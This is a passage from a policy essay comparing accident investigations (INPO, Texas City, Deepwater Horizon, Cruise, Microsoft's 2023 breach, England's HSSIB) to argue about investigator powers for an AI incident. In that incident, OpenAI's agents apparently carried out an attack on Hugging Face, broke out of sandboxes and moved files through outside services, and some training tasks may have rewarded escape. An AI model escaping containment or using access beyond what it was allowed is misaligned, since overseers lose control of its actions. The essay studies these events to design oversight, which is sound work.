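American nuclear companies also have their own evaluator, which they created after the Three Mile Island accident. President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979, after about six months. It blamed faulty equipment less than poor training, confusing procedures and a widespread belief that reactors were already safe enough. It criticised the NRC severely and called on the industry to set and police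 its own standards of excellence.

It found that a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant had stuck open in September 1977 and misled the operators, much as a similar valve would at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and the crew worked out the problem in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had warned internally that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

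In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to spread such lessons. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies. They watch the work, interview staff, compare the plant with the best in the industry and give it a rating. The company receives the report in confidence, which makes it easier for employees to be frank.

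INPO cannot fine a company or take away its licence, so it relies on other kinds of pressure. At an annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants' ratings compare with those of their peers, and a poor rating is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The NRC can shut down a plant whose managers ignore its problems for too long.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO worked because companies believed a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, so each had a direct interest in how well the others ran their reactors. Many managers had also served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and shared its strict professional standards. But Rees did not think peer pressure was enough without the NRC in the background.

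His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant's management during the 1980s, but the company made large changes only after the NRC acted. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders bluntly that their management had failed, and senior executives left.

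The NRC and INPO keep their work separate. NRC inspectors may review INPO's evaluations, but their public reports may not list INPO's conclusions or mention its ratings (NRC, 2026). If INPO finds something serious enough for the NRC to track, the NRC must inspect and document it independently. These rules protect frank discussion within the industry without letting a company use a confidential report to hide a hazard. But the public cannot judge how good INPO's evaluations are. INPO had been visiting Davis-Besse while the corrosion spread, and its confidential evaluations did not prevent the damage.

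AI companies could set up something similar, and their embedded evaluators already have some of the same advantages, but the companies would be under less pressure to cooperate. In INPO's early years, most nuclear companies were local monopolies that lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. They may share some of the damage when one of them has a serious incident, since the Hugging Face attack led to calls for rules that would cover them all. But if an AI company ignores an evaluator, the evaluator has no equivalent of the NRC to turn to, and the company doesn't need an operating licence that a regulator could suspend.

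## Did different investigators of the same accident find different things?

The companies involved commissioned inquiries into the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, and a 2023 collision involving a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. Public authorities also carried out their own investigations of each accident.

### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the control room display showed about 8 feet. Soon afterwards, liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near office trailers that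 BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent. This account comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents much as the NTSB investigates transport accidents. It can issue subpoenas and make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. Its investigators reached the refinery the next morning. BP had already set up its own team, led by one of its executives, John Mogford.

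In August 2005, after another serious fire at the refinery, the CSB prompted the third inquiry by urging BP to commission an independent panel on safety at all its North American refineries. This was the CSB's first urgent recommendation. BP agreed, paid for the panel and chose former Secretary of State James Baker to lead it.

| | BP's internal team | CSB | Baker Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned and paid for by | BP | The federal government | BP, at the CSB's urging |
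| Powers | An employer's control of its site and staff | Subpoenas, though BP cooperated | None; BP promised broad access |
| People | A BP executive, six people from the refinery and three from other BP businesses | CSB investigators and outside specialists | 11 members, with staff and consultants |
| Length | Under nine months | Two years | Nearly 15 months |
| Evidence | Collected jointly with the contractors involved | 370 interviews and over 30,000 documents | Over 700 interviews and 340,000 pages, plus a survey |
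| Scope | Causes of the explosion | The explosion, BP's management and OSHA | Safety management at five refineries, but not the explosion's root causes |

BP's team published an interim report after eight weeks. It attributed the explosion to personnel failures before and during the restart, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005). The final report in December also described a refinery where staff lacked trust and motivation, managers had not made safety a consistent priority, and people had grown used to high risk. It found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put others in danger.

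The extra months clearly improved BP's account. But the cultural problems the team listed were at the refinery, and the team did not trace them to the executives in London who set the refinery's budget.

### What the Chemical Safety Board added

The CSB modelled its work on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, whose members had warned against stopping at the broken part and the person nearest to it. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's top executives had weakened safety at Texas City. BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. The CSB also criticised BP's board for having no member responsible for checking how well the company prevented major accidents.

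It also investigated OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, which neither of the other inquiries set out to do. OSHA had inspected the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising the danger of a catastrophe. In 1992 it cited a similar vent stack there as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight* reports that OSHA had carried out only one inspection of the refinery's systems for preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases.

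A chronology accompanying the CSB chairman's remarks on the Baker Panel (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*) shows how long the CSB's findings took. Investigators pointed out the danger of the trailers within three days, and identified the flooded tower, the vent stack and the failed alarms within about three months. They did not announce their findings on corporate cost-cutting until October 2006, 19 months after the explosion. Their count of earlier serious releases from the same stack rose from four in the preliminary findings of October 2005 to eight in the final report. If the CSB team had stopped after three months, it would have explained the explosion itself quite well but largely missed the role of BP's leadership.

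### Why people trusted a panel that BP paid for

*Controversy Over BP Panel* (2005) quotes Allan Jamail, a pipefitters' union official, who said that no one could accurately call a panel hired by BP independent. When James Baker agreed to lead the panel, he and his wife sold 675 BP shares. His law firm had represented BP. BP's chief executive, John Browne, appointed the members and judged whether they had conflicts of interest.

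The Baker Panel's charter, printed with its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007), limited what BP could do after that. Only a majority of the panel could remove a member. BP could comment on the report and ask for factual corrections, but the panel had sole control of the text, and the report had to go to the CSB, BP's workforce and the public. OpenAI's reviewers had no comparable protection against redactions.

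The CSB had also publicly asked that the inquiry include certain kinds of members and cover certain topics, so BP could not quietly narrow it. The members included a union official who monitored refinery safety, a former CSB board member, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT specialist in the safety of complex systems.

To hear from people who might fear their employer, the panel's staff interviewed more than 300 hourly BP workers without a company lawyer or union representative in the room, and promised not to tell BP what the workers said. The panel also ran an anonymous survey, which 72% of the refineries' 10,298 employees and contractors completed.

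The panel's findings are the best evidence of its independence. It found significant safety problems at all five refineries and named Browne, the chief executive who had appointed it. MarketWatch (2007) reported the panel's view that BP's refineries would probably have performed better if Browne had shown comparable leadership on preventing major accidents. Merritt, who led the agency that had asked for the panel, called its work thorough, independent and credible.

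The panel also found a problem that no other investigator did. In March 2006, its consultants visited BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, which an investigation confined to the Texas City explosion would have had no reason to examine. They found that seven of eight pressure-relief assemblies on one tower showed higher pressure than they should, which could have made the relief system ineffective. Refinery staff had recorded the readings every quarter for two years but had treated the problem mainly as a matter of cost and reliability. The refinery fixed it within two days.

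### What the panel could not say

The panel's charter barred it from assigning blame or duplicating the CSB's search for root causes. This was reasonable while the CSB was doing that work, but it meant the panel's report could not replace an accident investigation.

The panel did not doubt BP's good faith, but it had no subpoena power and took no testimony under oath. BP withheld legally privileged documents, some documents it considered sensitive, and certain emails, and nobody made a general search of the company's email. Company lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers. At Texas City, BP asked the panel to use the work of an auditor BP had hired under a settlement with OSHA. The panel agreed, provided that the auditor had full access and the panel's consultants could observe and do extra work.

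The CSB found that BP's cost-cutting had harmed safety, but the panel was much more cautious. It wrote that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety to save money. Both findings can be true, because cuts can do harm without anyone intending it, but someone who read only the panel's report would know much less about the cuts.

The panel was probably cautious mainly because its remit was to study how five refineries managed safety in 2006, while the CSB was tracing the history of one explosion. The panel examined about 175,000 pages on Texas City alone, and BP also gave it every document the company had produced for the people suing over the explosion. Missing emails may also have contributed to the panel's caution, since the CSB used BP's correspondence as well as its audits when it examined spending.

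### What changed after Texas City

BP said it would implement the panel's recommendations, according to Reliable Plant. One of these was to hire an independent monitor for at least five years and publish the monitor's annual reports, which let outsiders check whether BP kept its promise.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) made 26 recommendations to nine organisations, and by March 2025 it had closed 25 of the recommendations as successfully addressed, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). The CSB asked for new rules on trailers in October 2005, well before its final report, so a long investigation need not delay an urgent remedy. The American Petroleum Institute, which writes technical standards for the industry, banned lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas of refineries. The industry also adopted standards on worker fatigue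 and on measuring the risk of major accidents.

The only CSB recommendation still open is for OSHA to require a safety review before a company cuts budgets, reduces staff or reorganises in ways that could affect the risk of a major accident. This recommendation was the closest to the CSB's distinctive finding about money, and OSHA had not adopted it two decades later.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

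The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas rose up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed designed to close the well in an emergency, failed to seal it, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped.

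Many bodies investigated. The table compares four of them.

| | BP | National Commission | Coast Guard and offshore regulator | CSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | September 2010 | January 2011 | April and September 2011 | June 2014 and April 2016 |
| Access | BP's staff and records; limited access to contractors | Voluntary cooperation; no subpoenas | Subpoenas, sworn hearings and the recovered blowout preventer | Subpoenas, which Transocean fought in court |
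| On the companies | Linked failures involving BP, Transocean and Halliburton | Bad management at all three | BP ultimately responsible; all three broke federal rules | Hidden faults in the blowout preventer; poor control of major hazards |
| On the regulator | No findings | Too weak, and compromised by its role in raising revenue | Stronger rules might have made a blowout less likely | Rules still inadequate after the first reforms |

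Mark Bly, BP's head of safety, led a team of more than 50 specialists from inside and outside the company. Their report described eight failures, from the cement to the blowout preventer, and attributed them to all three companies. Critics accused BP of shifting the blame, but the technical account was fairly good, and the commission's chief counsel later said he agreed with most of it. BP's team interviewed both of the company's supervisors on the rig within days. One of them later refused to testify at the government's hearings, citing his right not to incriminate himself.

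The main weakness of BP's report was that it said little about why three experienced companies had made so many mistakes on one well. Bly acknowledged that month to a National Academies committee that his team had not fully examined the deeper issues. The committee was conducting a separate review of the technology and practices involved.

### A commission without subpoenas

President Obama created the National Commission by executive order in May 2010. Former senator Bob Graham and William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, led it, and its five other members had backgrounds in environmental science and engineering (Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010)). The government paid for it and gave it six months from its first meeting. In the order, Obama told federal agencies to cooperate with the commission and told the commission to avoid duplicating other inquiries,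 according to JURIST's *Obama commission to investigate BP Gulf oil spill* (2010).

An executive order could not give the commission subpoena power over companies. The House voted to grant it, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said he needed the power to resolve conflicts between the companies' accounts.

Halliburton voluntarily gave the commission the ingredients of its cement, and the commission had a Chevron laboratory test them. The laboratory could not produce a stable mixture. Halliburton's documents showed that some of its own tests before the blowout had also gone badly. The commission concluded that most of the mistakes at Macondo came from a failure of management. It noted that many of the risky decisions had saved the companies time and money, but it did not claim that anyone had deliberately traded safety for money.

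The commission's most distinctive findings concerned the government, and it did not need to subpoena any company to reach them. The Minerals Management Service both regulated offshore drilling and collected the revenue from it. The commission found that pressure for revenue had weakened safety regulation for decades, and that the agency lacked the money and expertise to oversee drilling in deep water.

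The commission lacked compulsory powers, but it used testimony from the joint investigation by the Coast Guard and the regulator, which had them, so its work doesn't show that such powers made no difference. The commission also faced complaints about its independence. According to SEJ's *Spill Commission Defends Its Top Lawyer*, a consumer group called for Bartlit's resignation because his law firm had once represented Halliburton, and the commission refused. Baker had faced a similar complaint when BP chose him.

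### The regulator's own investigation

The joint investigation questioned witnesses under oath in public. Specialists working for it examined the blowout preventer after a salvage crew raised it from the seabed. They found that the drill pipe had bent inside the preventer, so the blades could not cut the pipe and close the well. BP's September report came too early to use this evidence.

The joint investigation was also the most direct about responsibility. The regulator's volume found BP ultimately responsible for the blowout and concluded that all three companies had broken federal safety rules. The regulator issued formal citations the following month. The volume was much gentler on the regulator itself. It accepted that stronger rules might have helped, but it did not describe an agency compromised by revenue, as the commission had. The regulator had a new name and a new director by then,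 but it was still judging its own record, as the NRC had to do at Davis-Besse. The commission, which had fewer powers but no past decisions to defend, criticized the regulator more strongly.

### The Chemical Safety Board's six years

Two congressmen asked the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) to investigate because of its work on BP at Texas City. The CSB (2010) agreed to send key investigators from that case, although it already had more open investigations than investigators. It planned to finish some cases quickly and drop some smaller ones. It also asked Congress to help it get documents that other investigators had already collected.

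Transocean refused to comply with several of the CSB's subpoenas, arguing that the agency had no authority over an accident on an offshore rig, which the company considered a marine matter. A federal district court ordered Transocean to comply in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the order in September 2014, with one judge dissenting. That was more than four years after the blowout, and the CSB had already published its first two volumes.

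The CSB's main technical discovery concerned the blowout preventer. It found wiring faults in both of the preventer's emergency control units, which earlier testing had not revealed. It also concluded that pressure inside the well could have bent the drill pipe even after the crew had closed some of the valves. A crew on another rig could therefore respond correctly and still end up with a pipe that the preventer's blades could not cut.

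In 2016 the CSB published its last two volumes, on the companies' management and on regulation. It argued that offshore rules were still too weak, even after the reforms that followed the spill. The government issued major new well control rules the same month, so the volumes came too late to influence them much.

The earlier reports also had limited influence on some reforms. In May 2010, before any of the four investigations had reported, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the Minerals Management Service. The commission had more influence on the industry's plans to police itself. It recommended a safety institute modelled partly on INPO, the nuclear industry's evaluator, and separate from the American Petroleum Institute. The industry created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

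None of these inquiries settled what each company owed. In 2014, after a trial with sworn witnesses and extensive access to company records, a federal judge found BP grossly negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

### Cruise, 2023

The Cruise case is smaller, but it resembles an AI incident more closely because the company held nearly all the data and the authorities at first depended on what it told them. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

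Cruise met officials the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it a video ending with the car's first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars without waiting for a full account of the cause.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response to the collision and the engineering company Exponent to study the car's behaviour. Over about three months the lawyers examined more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which was why the car tried to pull over.

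Cruise published the lawyers' findings in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before meetings with officials, but those who attended did not mention it. They had planned to rely on the video to show it, but poor internet connections had probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise's leaders had intended to mislead anyone.

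Federal authorities later took a harsher view of the company's conduct. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for crash reports that left out the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to a $500,000 fine. California's Public Utilities Commission imposed a smaller penalty for withholding information.

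The lawyers and the prosecutors agreed on the most important fact, that Cruise should have disclosed the dragging but left it out. They answered different questions about intent, because the lawyers considered whether particular leaders meant to deceive and the prosecutors charged the company. Still, anyone who read only the review Cruise paid for would probably have been surprised by the admission ten months later.

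Exponent's reconstruction seems to be the most detailed one publicly available, and the government did not clearly do better at explaining the technical cause. The authorities' advantage was that they had powers such as taking the cars off the road and punishing incomplete reports. Cruise never fully recovered, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Powers, scope and time

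These comparisons are far from a controlled experiment. Later investigators got some of their advantage from reading the earlier reports. The Baker Panel avoided the root causes because the CSB was already studying them, and the National Commission would have known less without the joint investigation's hearings. There are also only three cases, all involving large companies under heavy public pressure to cooperate.

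The largest differences between the findings seem to come from what each investigation covered. BP's inquiries focused mostly on the site and the sequence of failures. The CSB examined executives' budgets in its Texas City investigation because it had decided they were part of the accident, and the National Commission examined the offshore regulator for the same reason. The Baker Panel had a huge amount of evidence, but its charter barred it from explaining the explosion.

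Legal powers made the clearest difference when a company resisted or gave an incomplete account. Transocean eventually had to obey the CSB's subpoenas, and Cruise faced penalties for what it had left out. BP cooperated at Texas City, and the CSB had little need to compel it. The CSB's powers may have encouraged BP to cooperate, but nobody can know what it would have done without them.

More time helped investigators explain not only what broke but also why the company had let it break. BP's account of Texas City improved between May and December 2005, and the CSB's work on cost-cutting took even longer. The benefit of more time shrinks after a certain point. The CSB's last volumes on Deepwater Horizon contained useful findings, but six years is too long to wait if people are making the important rules in the meantime.

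These cases suggest that the August reviewers at OpenAI needed a wider scope more than they needed extra weeks. A company can grant a wider scope without a new law, as BP did in 2005 when it agreed to a broad and critical inquiry. But BP agreed after a federal agency that was already investigating the accident had publicly asked for such an inquiry. No agency was in that position when OpenAI negotiated its seven questions.

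## Does an investigation need the power to compel evidence?

OpenAI could turn down any request from the August reviewers, and it turned down their request for a broader set of data. An investigator with compulsory powers could have insisted. Such an investigator can also question people and obtain documents that a company has never mentioned.

The argument for relying on consent is that people may say more to investigators their company has invited in than to investigators who can compel them to answer. Wijk and colleagues described OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and collaborative, and the reviewers were working inside the company eight days after it disclosed the incident. If the researchers had been answering subpoenas, company lawyers would probably have sat in and advised them to answer only the question asked. Compulsion can also be slow, as it was when Transocean fought the Chemical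 Safety Board's subpoenas in court.

Companies often cooperate with investigators who could compel them, so it is hard to separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of the power to compel. A government body that investigated serious incidents without that power is therefore a useful case.

### A review board without subpoenas

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, after a series of major hacks, and its designers modelled it on the NTSB. *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes it as an advisory body of government and private-sector members with a direct path to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the President. Members had other jobs, some at technology companies, so a competitor's employee might help review a company. The board gathered evidence by asking organisations for briefings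 and written answers. It could not issue subpoenas, and nobody had to follow its recommendations.

The Board's first review, in July 2022, concerned Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. A flaw that became public in December 2021 let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The Board heard from about 80 organisations and individuals and concluded that vulnerable copies of Log4j could remain in use for a decade or longer.

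The Log4j review was an easy test of whether an investigation can rely on voluntary cooperation. Volunteers maintain Log4j and anyone can read its code, so no single company held the evidence. Most of the organisations that spoke to the Board were also dealing with a mistake they hadn't made. The Board's third review was a much harder test, because one company had made the product, run the systems and kept the records.

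### What Microsoft could not explain

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret that a computer system uses to mark logins as genuine, which let them forge logins. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had planned to retire it in 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for business and government accounts too.

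Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a rogue insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and was still investigating them nine months later. It did not have the logs to show how or when the theft happened.

In September 2023, however, Microsoft published a blog post saying it had finished its technical investigation. According to the post, the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but left the post as it was, and told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal communications.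 It corrected the post on March 12, 2024, as the Board was finishing its work.

The Board still thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation and believed that the company had answered every question as well as it could. But it also found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and it suggested that the company's leaders consider postponing new features until security had improved. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote that April in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its foundations.

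So the Board was able to write a frank report even though it relied on consent. It was not limited to questions that Microsoft had approved. It also interviewed other large cloud providers and found that they had security controls that Microsoft lacked, which made it hard to argue that the whole industry had the same weakness. The August reviewers at OpenAI made no such comparison because safeguards were outside their scope. A government team could ask Anthropic and Google how they isolate their test agents, and might well get an answer without a subpoena.

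### Would a subpoena have helped?

A subpoena could not have shown what happened to the key, because the logs did not exist. It probably wouldn't have produced the legal advice either, since attorney-client privilege generally holds against a subpoena. The Board knew in November, without a subpoena, that the blog post was wrong, but customers went on relying on it for another four months. The Board could have told them in a short public statement, like the NTSB's preliminary reports.

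The case for compulsion is stronger for the decisions that led to the breach. Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand. It stopped in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage, and had no system to replace keys automatically or flag old ones. The Board called this a troubling example of how the company made decisions, but its account rests largely on what Microsoft said in meetings. Emails from the time might have shown who knew that the 2016 key still worked, whether anyone objected, and what a fix would have cost. The Chemical Safety Board used similar correspondence when it examined BP's spending.

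Compulsion also helped elsewhere in the same case. The hackers had rented a server from an American company. The government served legal process on that company and had a copy of the server's disk by June 21, five days after the State Department reported the break-in to Microsoft. The disk contained valuable information on the hackers' methods, and analysis of the server later revealed another compromised State Department account.

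The server company was not a suspect, but a company like it may need a legal order before it can share a customer's data. Microsoft said that the law and its contracts limited what it could tell the government about victims without their consent. The same problem could arise with AI agents. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents exchanged files through outside services, and OpenAI could not have consented to a search of those services' records.

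In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board, which was then examining Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. Nobody was left to finish that review, and the Microsoft report was the last those members completed. The department had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the Board in law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress had not done so. Without its own statute, the Board depended on each administration's willingness to keep it. An administration could just as easily dismiss the members of an AI investigation body created by executive order.

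### Why causes go unwritten

Appeals to privilege like Microsoft's are common. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Work-product immunity protects material prepared because a lawsuit is likely. If a company's lawyer hires the technical experts who investigate a breach, the company can often argue that one or both protect their findings.

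In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined how this affects investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Early participants were uncomfortable with being recorded, so the researchers made no recordings, and one took notes while another asked questions. They later sent each participant a summary and asked for corrections.

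None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One forensic investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Avoiding written reports seems to have become more common after a 2020 court decision about a breach at the bank Capital One, which made lawyers doubt that they could keep such reports from plaintiffs. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of his cases produced a written report before the decision, and at most a quarter did afterwards.

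When investigators do write a report, lawyers influence what it says. A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether he could write that a server was vulnerable. Lawyers are especially wary of recommendations, because if a report lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, a plaintiff can cite the other six after the next breach. Many lawyers thought it was enough to give the advice orally, but investigators said that details got lost and that the employees who heard the advice might leave. They also said that companies with good security were more likely to document incidents, because they had less to fear from a report than careless ones.

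Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cannot show how common each practice is. They did not speak to companies' in-house general counsel, and many of the lawyers they interviewed came from firms that work closely with insurers. But the lawyers were describing their own conduct and had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

Much of this probably applies to an AI company that expects lawsuits. OpenAI faced inquiries from several authorities within months of the attack, so its lawyers had to assume that anything its staff wrote about the causes might appear in court. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired partly to help those lawyers, reported that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. OpenAI still published a technical report, so legal caution does not always stop a company from publishing.

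Records of what the agents did should be fairly safe from claims of privilege. Courts have mostly refused to protect documents a company would have created anyway. For example, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross could not withhold security audits it had carried out before a breach in 2015. Developers usually create transcripts in the ordinary course of testing, so a court might well treat transcripts the same way.

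The explanation of what the agents did is more at risk. Suppose an engineer suspects that a group of training tasks rewarded agents for breaking out of their sandboxes. She might mention this only in a call with the company's lawyers, because a plaintiff's lawyer may eventually read anything she puts in an email. The people who design the next set of tasks may then never hear about it. A subpoena for documents would turn up nothing, but an investigator who could take testimony might still learn about it, because privilege protects what she told the lawyers and not the facts she knows about the tasks.

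Privilege could also discourage companies from giving evaluators access. A company can lose the protection by showing privileged material to outsiders, and courts disagree about whether showing it to a regulator has the same effect. Congress has addressed this in one area, with a 2022 law that lets companies report cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure without losing privilege.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a broader exchange in which the law would keep a company's work on an incident confidential, whether or not a lawyer directed it, and the company would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Engineers could then write candidly about causes, and outsiders would get the basic facts. Plaintiffs would lose some documents that help them now, but the present rules would be of little use to them if companies stopped writing those documents.

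### Protecting what witnesses say

England's health service has a version of this exchange for individual witnesses. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients. *Contrasting the duty of candour and the safe space*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, says HSSIB has stronger powers than its predecessor to require cooperation and can protect the information people give it. The MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* describes a bargain in which HSSIB can compel healthcare professionals to cooperate but is not allowed to disclose what they submit.

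The *Health and Care Act 2022* protects the information, documents, equipment and other items that HSSIB holds for its investigations. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses this material commits an offence if they know or suspect that the law forbids the disclosure. HSSIB's *How we investigate* adds that its investigations do not apportion blame and that courts cannot usually admit its reports as evidence.

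Suppose a nurse tells HSSIB that she skipped a safety check because her ward was short of staff. HSSIB can publish a finding that understaffing led people to skip checks, but it normally cannot give her employer the notes of her interview.

HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists four exceptions:

- HSSIB may disclose material if it reasonably believes this is necessary to address a serious and continuing safety risk.
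- It may share material where an investigation requires it, for instance by sending out a draft report for comment.
- It may disclose material for the investigation or prosecution of certain offences. HSIB's *Tackling health inequity*, from the predecessor body, describes these as offences under the same Act.
- The High Court may order disclosure, and HSSIB can argue against it.

The ministers who proposed the law wanted a further exception for coroners, who investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. The Medical Defence Union, which defends doctors against claims, objected in *Creating a safe space in investigations* that coroners could then routinely request material naming individual staff, which would make staff less open. In the Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill (Sixteenth sitting) Debate* (2021), a minister acknowledged the disagreement over how broad the protection should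 be. The final law left the exception out, so a coroner who wants the material has to apply to the High Court.

The doctors' argument is plausible, but bereaved families have good reason to dislike the result. They may know that a public body holds a frank account of how their relative died and that its staff could be prosecuted for showing it to them. A coroner must by law establish how someone died, and may have less evidence than HSSIB had. Courts sometimes order disclosure. Penningtons Manches Cooper describes a claim against Sheffield Teaching Hospitals in which the claimants won disclosure of material from a healthcare investigation.

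The objection is weaker if people can still get the original evidence from its source. HSSIB points out that other organisations can use their own powers to seek records. An AI statute could likewise protect what engineers and on-call staff tell investigators, but leave transcripts, training records and messages written before the incident available to courts and other authorities. If it protected those records too, a company could shield damaging evidence by giving it to the investigators.

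Protected disclosure works best at easing employees' fear of losing a job or a professional licence. It does less to ease a company's fear of damages, because plaintiffs can still use the published findings to identify evidence they can obtain elsewhere. A company might therefore discourage its staff from talking even if the law protected everything they said, which is a good reason to also give investigators the power to require testimony.

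Employees must also trust the body that holds their evidence. In 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Staff might be less willing to speak to investigators who work for their regulator, even if the legal protection stayed the same.

### Six separate powers

The term "compulsory powers" covers several powers, and Congress could grant some without the others. The table shows what each would have added to the August review.

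| Power | What investigators could do | Gap in the August review |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Order the company to keep records, systems and models unaltered | OpenAI decided what to keep and how |
| Enter | Work on site without an invitation and search company systems directly | Reviewers could request datasets but not search for them |
| Demand records | Obtain material the company has not offered | No broader dataset, no transcripts from the July 19 attack, and little from before July 7 |
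| Take testimony | Choose the witnesses and question them under oath | Conversations were voluntary, and the people on call in June were outside the scope |
| Run the model | Test the model involved, under secure conditions | OpenAI had locked away the main model |
| Publish | Decide what the public reads, within legal limits | OpenAI could redact most non-public information |

None of these six powers would help much if the law also confined investigators to the seven questions that OpenAI accepted. With a wider scope, direct access to the company's systems might have been the most useful power in the first week. OpenAI's first search for transcripts had missed most of the agents' activity, apparently by accident, so a demand for "all relevant transcripts" might have produced the same incomplete set. Investigators who could run their own searches would have been more likely to notice that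 transcripts were missing.

Testimony would be most useful for investigating people's decisions. The reviewers had to accept several assurances from OpenAI, including one that they had missed no critical steps between June 26 and July 6. That assurance may well be true, but an investigator who could question the engineers separately, under oath, would not have to rely on the company's statement.

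The power to run the model is the least familiar of the six, and the Microsoft case shows why it is valuable. CISA tried to recreate the hackers' activity. Without the stolen key, it could not forge a login, but it reproduced the way the hackers extracted email. It concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in one log, so anyone who kept that log could detect a similar attack. The August reviewers faced a similar limit because they could not run the main model.

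Some of these powers could do harm if officials used them carelessly. An order to preserve a dangerous model creates another target for theft, and a team that publishes too freely could teach others how to repeat an attack. These risks are good reasons for security rules and a careful review before publication, but much weaker reasons to leave such decisions to the company under investigation.

### Records that no longer exist

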